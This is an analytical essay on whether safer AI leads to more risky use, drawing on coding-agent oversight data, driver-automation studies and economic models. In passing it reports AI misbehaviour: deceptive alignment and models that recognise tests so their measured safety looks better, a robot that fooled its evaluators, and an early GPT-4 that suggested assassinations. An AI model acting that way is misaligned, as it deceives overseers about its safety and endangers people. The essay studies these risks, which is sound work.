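There is no good record of how AI use responds to safety, but there is some evidence of how it responds to price. Fortune reported that token prices fell and spending rose, which suggests that use responds strongly to price, because if nothing else changes, a lower price raises total spending only when the elasticity of demand is above 1.

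If the price had fallen tenfold and spending had doubled over the same period, people would have bought twenty times as many tokens. The elasticity would be the logarithm of 20 divided by the logarithm of 10, or about 1.3. This is only an illustration, because Fortune's two figures cover different periods.

It probably also overstates how much people respond to price. Models became much better in those years, and more people learned what they could do, so use would have grown even at a constant price. Token use can also grow faster than the number of questions people ask, because a model that reasons at length may use ten times as many tokens to answer one question.

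Even an accurate price elasticity would not directly show how use responds to safety. Mistakes may be only a small part of a customer's full cost, so demand that is very elastic to price may respond little to safety. In the earlier hospital example, where mistakes made up a tenth of the full cost, an elasticity of 1.3 would mean that halving the rate of mistakes raised use by about 7 per cent, a rebound of 7 per cent. If mistakes made up half the cost, both figures would be about 45 per cent.

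Customers also see a price at once, but they may need months of experience to notice that a model fails less often, and they can easily be wrong about it. Many of the worst harms fall on people other than the customer. If an AI system helps a stranger attack a power station, a company that uses the same system does not pay for the damage, so making the attack less likely does not make the system cheaper for that company.

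Some safety measures raise the price of using AI. If OpenAI monitored customers' tasks as closely as its own research and added the full 20 per cent to what it charged, an elasticity of 1.3 would imply about a fifth less use. A monitor that halved the rate of incidents would cut their number by about 61 per cent, and the rebound would be minus 21 per cent because use had fallen. Besen and Johnson made the same argument about efficiency standards that raise the cost of an appliance. However, a company might absorb the cost, or customers might pay more for a system they trust.

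### Partial, full or none?

A full offset is most plausible for frontier models that a developer has already built but is holding back until its safeguards are good enough. In that case, a safety gain leads almost directly to a release, and the developer's standard determines how much risk remains. But the developer may raise that standard, as OpenAI did after July, or a rival's release may push it to release its model before the safeguards are ready.

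There is little evidence that safety concerns are holding back most everyday uses of AI. Companies already sell chatbots and coding tools as widely as they can, and customers mostly keep using them despite their doubts. Making these products safer should therefore lower total risk by nearly as much as it would if people's behavior didn't change. Some of the reduction would be offset by extra use where mistakes had been expensive, and by any drop in how carefully people check the work.

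Overall, the evidence fits a partial offset that is probably growing, because developers are withholding more capable and more dangerous systems than they were in 2024. No one has measured the offset, which would require knowing when a company would have released each model if its safeguards had been no better. Companies rarely publish their planned dates. Delays such as GPT-6.1's offer a start, since the planned release, the fault that stopped it and the date of its successor are all public, but one cancelled release at one company is far too little evidence to estimate the size of the offset.

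## Do people relax more than a safety gain warrants?

People usually check less of what an AI system does as it comes to seem safer. This is over-reliance only if they check less than the system's actual record justifies, but total risk can rise either way.

Suppose a programmer reviews the code that an AI agent writes. Each review takes 4 minutes and catches 80 per cent of serious mistakes, and a mistake that gets through takes 10 hours to repair. If the agent makes 10 serious mistakes in 1,000 tasks, a review saves 4.8 minutes of repairs on average, so it is worth doing. An update then cuts the mistakes to 5 in 1,000. A review now saves only 2.4 minutes, so the programmer sensibly stops reviewing, and the number of serious mistakes that get through rises from 2 to 5 in every 1,000 tasks.

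Her trust is justified, because she used to spend about 87 hours on reviews and repairs over 1,000 tasks and now spends 50. But the update has left anyone else harmed by the mistakes worse off. If the update had achieved nothing and she had stopped reviewing because she believed it had worked, all 10 mistakes would get through and she would spend 100 hours repairing them. She would then have relied on the agent too much, and both she and the others would be worse off.

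The number of mistakes that get through is the number the agent makes multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. If the agent makes half as many mistakes, the reviewer cancels the gain by missing twice the share. A reviewer who used to catch 95 per cent would only have to slip to 90. One who used to catch 80 per cent would have to slip to 60, and one who caught less than half could not cancel the gain even by giving up reviewing. Careful reviewers can therefore cancel the gain with a smaller lapse because they have more caution to lose, just as restrained developers have more restraint to give up.

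### Letting coding agents run

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions.

The rise may not mean that each user came to trust the agent more. People who found it unreliable had probably stopped using it before their 750th session, and Anthropic noted that some users were changing a default they disliked. But the longest stretches of unattended work also grew steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without a jump when a new model came out. This suggests that people relaxed partly because they had used the agent for a while without trouble, not only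 because it had improved.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic took this as a sign that experienced users were still supervising, but by letting the agent run and stepping in when it went wrong. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt. Anthropic's reading is plausible, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. In 17 per cent of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* pointed out that even experienced users left more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

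Among Anthropic staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Whether that 39 per cent fall was warranted depends on the initial success rate. If the rate rose from 30 to 60 per cent, failures fell by 43 per cent, about as much as interventions did. If it rose from 10 to 20 per cent, failures fell by only 11 per cent, and staff relaxed much more than the improvement warranted.

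### Do people catch what matters?

A better test of over-reliance is to show people something dangerous and see whether they stop it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test, which Anthropic paid a research vendor to run with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests.

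The commands were as dangerous late in a session as early on, so the fall in vigilance cannot have been a response to better safety. It looks more like habit. Real users approve 97 per cent of such requests, which is weak evidence by itself because most requests are harmless. But they reject 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent presents, so people do exercise judgement when asked about something worth thinking about.

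The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer guarding a company's database. They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. The experiment also did not vary what testers believed about the agent's safety. To find out whether reassurance makes people check less, researchers would have to give two groups the same system and tell only one that it had become safer.

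Tiredness may reduce people's checking of AI as much as confidence does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who found it more demanding to monitor an agent were also more likely to say that they approved code they did not fully understand. A survey cannot show which caused the other, but people worn out by supervision may stop checking whether or not they trust the system. Of the answers to a question about what would make developers grant an agent more autonomy, 66 per cent mentioned reliability and 59 per cent mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them.

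Anthropic used its results to argue for *auto mode*, in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks risky ones, so that users don't have to approve them. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. People caught only 6 commands that it missed, so in this test they lost very little protection by not checking.

Auto mode may also lead people to do more. Anthropic reports that its business customers who use it ship about 25 per cent more code changes. If dangerous commands grew in proportion, the number getting through would be about 14 per cent of the original total instead of 11, compared with 86 per cent under human review. This rebound would offset about 4 per cent of the safety gain. These estimates rely on a company's own figures about a product it sells, and the customers who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway. An agent that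 runs for hours may also do new kinds of damage that the test did not include. Still, on these figures, the number of dangerous commands would have to rise almost eightfold to cancel the gain.

### Drivers who stop watching the road

Cars offer a long record of people supervising a machine that mostly works. *Partial automation* keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Reports Many People Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* (2022) describes a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. The survey found that regular users often treated their cars as fully self-driving despite widespread warnings.

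Two studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed drivers for a month to see how their attention changed. In the first, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unaided. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) divides the volunteers into three groups by when they took part, because Volvo updated the software during the study. In two groups, drivers were more distracted in the second fortnight than in the first, as we would expect if they were growing used to the system. The third group was distracted from the start, for more than 30 per cent of the time the system was on. These nine people did a lot of motorway driving, where the system works best, so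 they may have learned to trust it sooner.

Adaptive cruise control did not have this effect in an earlier study of the same Volvo model. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were less likely to become disengaged when using it than when driving manually. Adaptive cruise control handles the speed but leaves the steering to the driver, and drivers may stay alert when they still have to do part of the driving.

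The second monthlong study, reported in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), followed 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot or any similar system as they drove about 12,000 miles with it on. The car reminded them to pay attention when it did not detect their hands on the wheel. If they did not respond, it sounded alarms and eventually shut Autopilot off for the rest of the trip. Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders rose by 26 per cent per mile while escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel. Around the time of the reminders, they also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often than before.

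The car measured pressure on the wheel as a stand-in for attention, and these drivers learned to apply pressure even when they were inattentive. The escalated warnings alone would therefore wrongly suggest that they had become safer. About half of the reminders also went to people who already had a hand on the wheel, so the signal was wrong in both directions.

### Did the distraction cause crashes?

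Drivers who pay less attention do not necessarily crash more, because the car is doing some of the driving. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared police-reported crashes of Nissans and BMWs with and without partial automation. The BMW system made no significant difference. Nissans with partial automation had 26 per cent fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Nissans with only automatic emergency braking, which looks like a real benefit.

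But the same Nissans had 43 per cent fewer rear-end crashes on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. Something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Cicchino identified headlights as one likely cause, since they were generally better on the cars with partial automation. Their advantage in avoiding lane-departure crashes was largest on motorways in the dark.

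These results fit either full risk compensation, in which the driver's distraction causes as many crashes as the system prevents, or a system that makes little difference because people use it on few of their trips. IIHS (2024) acknowledges that neither police records nor insurance claims showed whether the system was on when a car crashed. The cars were also between five and eleven years old, and newer systems may do better. The evidence for distraction is fairly strong, though it comes from small groups. The effect of that distraction on crashes is unknown.

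Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, clearly works. MITRE, a US research organisation, found up to 60 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes among cars that have it. Drivers notice it only in an emergency, so it gives them little reason to relax on an ordinary trip. This fits Hedlund's condition that people compensate only for protection they notice.

Fully driverless cars also avoid the problem, because they have no driver whose attention can wander. IIHS reported in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had crash rates 68 per cent lower than human drivers, although it wanted a better way of tracking their safety as they spread. Over-reliance seems most dangerous with partial automation, when a system works well enough that people stop watching but not well enough to manage without them. Coding agents may now be at a similar stage for difficult work. On Anthropic's service for outside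 software developers, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the simplest actions but only 67 per cent of the most complex.

### A false sense of security

Developers and governments can also relax too much, and their mistakes affect far more people than those of a single programmer or driver. Guest and colleagues describe several ways in which alignment work could give them false confidence.

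A developer may misjudge its own system. Guest and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Companies can also underestimate hostile users. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after internet trolls got it to post abuse. Safeguards may also cover only part of a danger. If a developer trains a model not to help anyone make a weapon from one virus, officials might not realise that the model would still help with other pathogens.

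Governments reassured by the good behaviour of today's systems might put off measures such as licences for more powerful ones. A developer might also do safety work mainly to look responsible and so avoid regulation or a boycott. Guest and colleagues call this "safety-washing", after "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment.

A developer may mislead others in this way without intending to. In 2024 Ren and co-authors compared language models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests) with their scores on general ability, and found that many of the safety scores rose along with ability. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its safety scores improve and announce progress on safety when it had only made the model more capable. The higher scores might still reflect something useful, since a more knowledgeable model makes fewer factual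 mistakes. But they would not show that safety had kept up with the greater harm a more capable model can do.

A safety test is more informative if a more capable model can fail it. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra seem to have met this condition, since the company reportedly withheld the model because it was less honest than its predecessor.

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model recognises it. Guest and colleagues discussed *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with harmful goals behaves well during training so that its developer will release it. In 2023 they considered it hypothetical because models did not seem capable of such sophisticated deception. Recent models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which is one of the abilities a deceptive model would need. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily behave worse outside it, but its good behaviour in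 the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 4 of every 1,000 real tasks. It recognises half of its developer's tests and does nothing harmful in those, so its measured rate is 2 in 1,000. If its successor is just as harmful in real use but recognises 90 per cent of the tests, its measured rate is 0.4 in 1,000, and it looks five times as safe as the old model.

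### Misjudging the gain

Trammell worked out how such mistakes affect risk compensation. In his basic model, *S* is the amount of safety work, and *k* is how much better the developer thinks life without the system is than a catastrophe. Suppose the developer thinks its systems are as safe as if people had done *m* times as much safety work as they really have. It then chooses more exposure than it would if it knew the truth, and once it deploys, the real chance of survival is

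survival = e^(−(m − k ÷ S))

If *m* is 1, the developer judges the danger correctly, and the formula is the same as before. If *m* is 2, survival is much lower. When *k* is 1 and safety work rises from 2 to 10, survival falls from 0.22 to 0.15, compared with a fall from 0.61 to 0.41 when *m* is 1. The direction of safety work's effect on survival still depends only on whether *k* is positive, zero or negative.

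The mistaken developer also starts deploying too early. When *k* is 1 and *m* is 2, it begins once *S* passes 0.5 instead of 1.

The size of the offset depends on how much the developer believes each further advance achieves. Suppose a developer's *k* is zero and it starts with a correct view of the danger. Safety work then doubles, which makes each unit of exposure half as dangerous. If the developer knows this, it doubles its exposure and the chance of catastrophe stays at 63 per cent. If it believes that each unit has become 2.8 times safer, it multiplies its exposure by 2.8 and the chance rises to 76 per cent. If it believes that each unit is only 1.4 times safer, it multiplies its exposure by 1.4 and the chance falls to 51 per cent.

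Flawed safety tests seem more likely to make developers overestimate safety by a growing amount than by a constant one. If models get better at recognising tests as they become more capable, the gap between how safe they look and how safe they are will widen with each generation. A developer would then overestimate each safety gain and relax too much each time. A developer that distrusts its own test results could instead underestimate the gains, which would make it more cautious than necessary but preserve more of the added safety.

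A claimed safety gain may also not exist at all. The table uses the earlier example of an AI model that caused 4 serious incidents per million tasks, or 400 a year at 100 million tasks. It assumes that customers run 50% more tasks each time they believe the incident rate has halved.

| Update | Real rate per million | Believed rate | Tasks a year | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain, judged correctly | 2 | 2 | 150 million | 300 |
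| Real gain, overestimated | 2 | 1 | 225 million | 450 |
| Empty claim, believed | 4 | 2 | 150 million | 600 |

In this example, the rebound is 125 per cent when customers overestimate a real safety gain, but it could easily have been below 100 per cent if they had responded less. The update still makes every task safer, which limits the damage. If the claimed gain doesn't exist, incidents can only increase, because nothing offsets the extra use.

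Customers would probably discover either mistake from experience, since 450 or 600 incidents a year are hard to miss. Most of the drivers in the Tesla study got no such correction, because looking away from the road rarely causes a crash. A developer would also get no such correction for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Years without one would reassure the developer whether its systems were very safe or it had just been lucky.

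## Would more use of safer AI be a loss, and do the comparisons hold?

A household that starts heating a room it used to leave cold saves less energy than expected, but it gains a warm room. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) counts that warmth as a benefit. People use more heat or light when it gets cheaper because they value it more than the money it costs, so the extra use leaves them better off. Society loses only if the harm to others, such as pollution, outweighs that gain. Gillingham and colleagues therefore thought policies designed to suppress rebound would probably do more harm than good. The Breakthrough Institute's *E2e Scholars Acknowledge the Importance of Rebound* criticises parts of their work but endorses this point.

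Suppose fuel costs £1.50 a litre. The driver who switched from a car that burns 8 litres per 100 kilometres to one that burns 6 now pays 9p per kilometre instead of 12p, and he drives 17,000 kilometres a year instead of 15,000. The extra 2,000 kilometres were not worth 12p each to him, but they are worth at least 9p. If he gains an average of 1.5p on each, the extra driving makes him £30 a year better off and burns 120 litres. It is a net loss if each of those litres does more than 25p of harm that the price of fuel does not already cover. Even then, the new car is probably good overall, because he saves £450 a year on the distance he already drove and burns 180 litres less in total. But congestion and crashes depend on distance, not fuel, so those harms rise.

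The same calculation works for AI. The update halved serious incidents to 2 per million tasks. If it also leads customers to run an extra 50 million tasks a year, those tasks cause 100 incidents. If each incident costs outsiders £10,000, the extra tasks do £1 million of harm, or 2p each. Most customers would gain more than 2p from a task they chose to run, so the extra use is worth having even though it offsets half of the safety gain.

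Customers' choices are good evidence of what benefits them only if they know how often the model fails, and many people misjudge that. Gillingham and colleagues also distinguish a *zero-cost breakthrough*, which improves efficiency and changes nothing else, from an improvement caused by a policy, which may raise the price or change the product in other ways. AI updates usually combine several changes, because a model that makes fewer serious mistakes is often more capable too. Some of the extra use after an update is therefore due to the model's new abilities rather than its safety.

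### When others bear most of the harm

The economists' argument is much weaker when a disaster would mainly harm people who had no say in the decision. Guest and colleagues described this situation as a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society.

Suppose a developer gains 5 from deploying a system and loses 10 if it causes a disaster. If *p* is the chance of disaster, the developer expects 5 − 10*p*, so it deploys whenever the chance is below 50 per cent. Society also gains 5 but loses 100 in a disaster, so it should accept deployment only when the chance is below 5 per cent.

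| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain from deploying | Does it deploy? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1 | No | 0 |
| 49% | 0.1 | Yes | −44 |
| 30% | 2 | Yes | −25 |
| 10% | 4 | Yes | −5 |
| 5% | 4.5 | Yes | 0 |
| 1% | 4.9 | Yes | 4 |

Safety work that cuts the chance from 60 to 30 per cent leads the developer to deploy, and society expects to lose 25. Further safety work then helps, because the developer has already deployed and cannot respond by deploying again. Cutting the chance from 30 to 10 per cent recovers 20 of the 25. Funders of safety research therefore have strong reason to care whether the work will stop halfway.

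The valley narrows if the developer bears more of the harm. A developer that would lose 50 in a disaster deploys only when the chance is below 10 per cent. The valley also narrows if customers benefit. If they gain 15 on top of the developer's 5, society should accept any chance below 20 per cent, and the expected loss at a 30 per cent chance falls from 25 to 10. If customers gain 45, society's limit is 50 per cent, the same as the developer's, and the valley disappears. Developers rarely capture all the value of what they sell, so counting only their profits makes deployment look worse than it is.

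Guest and colleagues also point out that a badly aligned system is unlikely to be useful, so a developer may keep it off the market because nobody would buy it. Safety work could then lead to a release, even if the developer had never worried about a disaster. They list four ways alignment work could increase large-scale risk, roughly in order of expected harm, and put the valley third. They are still confident that people can reduce these problems enough to make alignment work very beneficial.

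### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that, on certain assumptions, safety measures for AI are "not merely pointless or useless, but actively dangerous".

They begin with a rock climber who you are certain will fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling in the end. If you refuse, she breaks a few bones, and if you give it to her, she may die. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

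1. *Certain failure.* AI will at some point fail badly. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* If we add a safety measure, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails than if we don't.
4. *Common decency.* Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

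Cappelen and colleagues present the conclusion that nobody should make AI safer as a puzzle, and invite readers to decide which premise to reject. They do not think the argument applies to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not lead to more dangerous instruments.

This differs from risk compensation because nobody has to become less careful. AI grows more powerful over time, so a safety measure does harm simply by postponing the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues mention compensation in passing, when they suggest that AI that seems safe will attract funding and so become dangerous sooner.

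Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to stay ahead of a danger that may have no upper limit, and they doubt it can, partly because every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, such as regulators and off-switches. They also argue that safety requires a precision that causing damage doesn't. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye, for example, can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. A powerful AI might help with safety as much as it adds to the danger, but the balance between the two would fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough to cause failure.

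Mitigators accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing harm is even harder than preventing it, and that measures to limit damage can affect when failures occur. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, but one that is equally likely to come in year 2 or year 18 does 164 on average, so making the timing less predictable adds harm even if the average date stays the same. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they make the climber less likely to fall and also give him something to grab on the way down. This is a large concession, since many AI safeguards also both prevent failures and limit damage. For example, a sealed test environment can prevent some attacks by an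 AI agent and contain others.

Holists object that the size of the first failure does not settle how bad the world will be overall. Cappelen and colleagues describe them as rejecting the comparison premise, but most holist replies accept that a safety measure makes the first failure worse. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless. Losing the village might lead the town to protect itself.

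Another holist reply is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This doesn't follow if people use one failure to make the next less likely, as crash investigators do in aviation. But learning can also support Cappelen and colleagues' side, because a small early failure may teach the same lesson as a large one while doing less harm. Guest and colleagues take a mild version of this view when they say that Microsoft's visibly misaligned Bing chatbot may have been good for the world.

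The remaining holist reply is that the good AI does before it fails may make up for the failure. Cappelen and colleagues think nobody can be confident of that, because the same power could do as much harm as good.

### Is failure certain?

Even Cappelen and colleagues think it implausible to be completely sure of an AI "Armageddon", since a superintelligent system might ignore people as people mostly ignore ants. It is easier to be sure that AI will one day cause 10,000 deaths. But humanity could recover from a failure of that size and change course, so the holists' replies have more force against an argument that rests on this smaller failure.

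The argument also depends on how close to certain the failure is. Suppose AI becomes steadily more powerful for 20 years and is then safe for good. Until then, it can fail at any moment at a constant rate *h* per year, and a failure after *t* years does *t* units of damage. The expected damage from the first failure is

expected damage = (1 ÷ h) × [1 − e^(−20h) × (1 + 20h)]

| Failure rate per year, *h* | Chance of failure within 20 years | Average year of failure, if one occurs | Expected damage |
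|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.05 | 63% | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.025 | 39% | 9.2 | 3.6 |

Cappelen and colleagues say that each time the failure rate halves, a failure, if it happens, comes later and does more damage. Halving the rate from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore raises the expected damage. Halving it again, to 0.05, lowers the expected damage because AI is much more likely to get through the 20 years without failing. In this example, safety work can backfire only while the chance of failure over the 20 years is above about 83 per cent, or about 77 per cent if damage grows with the square of time. Even then, a large enough cut in the rate lowers the expected damage. Cutting the rate from 0.2 to 0.025, for example, lowers it from 4.5 to 3.6.

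If the dangerous period never ended, the expected damage would be 1 ÷ *h*, so halving the rate *h* would double it. So the argument is valid when failure is certain. But someone who thinks there is, say, an even chance of avoiding disaster has good reason to want safer AI.

### Safer systems in the wrong hands

Alignment could also increase risk by making AI more obedient. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini responds to a 2024 paper in which Inchul Yum argued that alignment work is likely to make the world less safe, because malicious people can more easily use obedient systems. Yum's main example was the language agent, a program that uses a language model to pursue goals written in ordinary words. He concluded that the harms of aligned AI, such as cyberattacks and wider surveillance, outweigh benefits such as better cancer detection.

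Kirk-Giannini, who had earlier argued with Simon Goldstein that language agents reduce the risk of losing control of AI, agreed that malicious use is a serious danger. But he objected that most items on Yum's list would happen whether or not anyone solves alignment. Better surveillance and cancer detection, for example, depend on progress in image recognition and language models. To judge alignment work, we need to know how much it changes the chance of each outcome. Yum also left out the outcome that alignment is mainly meant to prevent, a catastrophe caused by an AI that nobody controls. He treated misaligned systems as mostly harmless, with examples such as software that mistranslates a name. Kirk-Giannini replied that people who worry about misalignment mean highly capable systems that competently do things nobody intended.

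This shows that Yum's case is incomplete, but not that alignment makes the world safer. That depends on whether alignment reduces the danger from uncontrolled AI more than it increases the danger from malicious people, which neither of them estimates.

Guest and colleagues argue that obedience is dangerous when the system's controller is malicious, as a totalitarian government might be. Most commercial systems are aligned with a developer that wants to prevent misuse, so better alignment makes them refuse more harmful requests. But a totalitarian government might have avoided a powerful system for fear of an accident, and that caution would have protected everyone else. Alignment would remove the fear, and if the government then used the system, that would be risk compensation.

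Training a system only to please its users can also increase misuse. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI never planned to release that version.

### What the extra use replaces

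Extra use of a safer system may also replace something more dangerous. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million kilometres and driverless taxis have 0.32, matching the 68 per cent gap that IIHS reported for Waymo. Each year the taxis drive 100 million kilometres and have 32 crashes, while people drive 200 million and have 200. If an update halves the taxis' crash rate and they take over all the human driving, their crashes rise from 32 to 48 a year, but total crashes fall from 232 to 48.

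| | Taxi crashes | Human drivers' crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 32 | 200 | 232 |
| After the update | 48 | 0 | 48 |

The roads have become almost five times as safe, but someone who counted only taxi crashes would find a rebound of 200 per cent. The update should have prevented 16 crashes, and the taxis instead have 16 more.

Taxi crashes rise by 16 after the update, so total crashes fall as long as more than 16 million of the extra 200 million kilometres, or 8 per cent, replace human driving, even if the rest are entirely new trips. Trips that replace a bus or train would do less good, because buses and trains are already safer than cars. The figure for Waymo also comes only from the places where it operates.

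The same reasoning applies to some other uses of AI. If customers leave a careless developer's model for a safer one, the safer developer's share of all incidents rises while the total number of incidents falls. The reasoning applies less well to the most capable models. A system that can break into well-protected computers without help does not replace a more dangerous tool that does the same thing, so extra use of it mostly adds to the danger.

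### Getting through a dangerous period faster

Extra use that adds danger now might still reduce it over a longer period. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) asked whether faster technological progress makes an *existential catastrophe* more likely, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. They used the term *state risk* for danger that depends each year on the level of technology, such as the danger to a society that knows how to make dangerous viruses but not how to stop them.

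With state risk, the chance of long-term survival depends on the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the yearly hazards. Faster progress means less time at each level of technology. If a society would spend ten years at a level with a hazard of 1 per cent a year, moving twice as fast cuts the cumulative hazard at that level from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. In one example, the probability of long-term survival is about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

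Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the yearly danger falls towards zero fast enough. Otherwise the cumulative hazard has no limit and a catastrophe is certain, as Cappelen and colleagues in effect assume. A temporary burst of progress would not change that, but a permanent acceleration could make survival possible if the danger was already falling, but too slowly. Stopping progress would not help, because the world would then face the same danger every year forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924, when the yearly danger may have been lower. People would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again, and if the world were sent back often enough, one of those standoffs would probably end in catastrophe.

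Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect the danger to fall. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Danger can therefore rise and later fall as a society develops, a pattern they call an *existential risk Kuznets curve*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly describes the benefit of speed as fewer dangerous years, though with more danger in each.

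The danger may instead come from developing something new, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call *transition risk*. Training an AI system far more capable than any before it might be one example. Stopping progress would remove this risk. If progress continues, the effect of going faster depends on how the yearly danger changes with speed. If the yearly danger is proportional to speed raised to the power *ζ*, doubling the speed multiplies the total danger by 2^(*ζ* − 1), because each step takes half as long.

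| *ζ* | Danger per year at double speed | Time taken | Total danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | Half | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | Half | Unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times | Half | 2 times |

If the risk from each new system doesn't depend on how many others people are developing, *ζ* is 1 and speed makes no difference. *ζ* is probably higher when AI developers are racing, because they have less time to learn from one system before building the next.

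Good policy can make faster growth less harmful, because people take more precautions when they face more danger at once. This works best when one precaution covers many risks. Monitoring a city's sewage for new diseases protects it against an accident at any laboratory, whereas protective equipment must be bought for each laboratory. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

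These results apply to faster progress across all technology. A safety gain in AI that led developers to hurry would speed up some technologies and not others, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner showed that this can greatly increase the risk. In one example, safety tools improve at a fixed pace and divide the yearly danger by (1 + *t*)² after *t* years. If other technology multiplies the danger by (1 + *t*)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If that technology speeds up and multiplies the danger by (1 + *t*)^1.5 while the safety tools improve no faster, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain.

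Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assumed that governments make good decisions about safety, though they cited work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that governments do far too little about existential risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that a lack of coordination could prevent the expected fall in danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner said their results were not an argument against regulating risky technology, because part of the benefit of growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner. Their argument gives some reason to welcome wider use of AI, such as for medicine or for defending computers against attack, but much less reason to welcome an AI race.

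### Where cars and boilers differ from AI

Some differences make an offset more likely with AI than with cars or household appliances. Laundry and driving take up people's time, which kept the rebound small in the Kansas washing machine trial and probably helped to reduce it among American drivers as they grew richer. AI agents can work unattended, and people have less reason to supervise a safer one. A safety gain can therefore reduce the time each task takes them, which makes extra use more likely.

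AI developers also have more room to respond than drivers do. A driver with better brakes can go only a little faster before speed limits or traffic constrain him, but a developer may have a much more capable model ready to release. Some developers also have formal rules for releasing a model once its safeguards are good enough, and drivers have nothing comparable.

Another difference makes an offset less likely for AI than for energy. When many people use less oil, its price falls and others use more. Gillingham and colleagues suspected that this effect alone takes back 20 to 30 per cent of the savings. Risk has no market price, so when one company makes its models safer, it does not become easier for other companies to take risks, unless they learn its methods.

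An AI developer also bears less of the harm it causes than a driver does, so it probably has less caution to give up as AI gets safer. But other people bear most of the harm from any caution it does give up. A catastrophe that would also destroy the developer is an exception, because fear of it could make even a selfish developer cautious.

Drivers get feedback whenever they brake or have a near miss. AI developers get similar feedback about small failures, but they cannot observe how much a new method has reduced the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. They have to rely on tests and theory, which can miss a real gain or exaggerate one. Studies of brakes and seat belts are therefore a better guide to how developers will respond to fewer everyday failures than to how they will respond to a lower risk of catastrophe.

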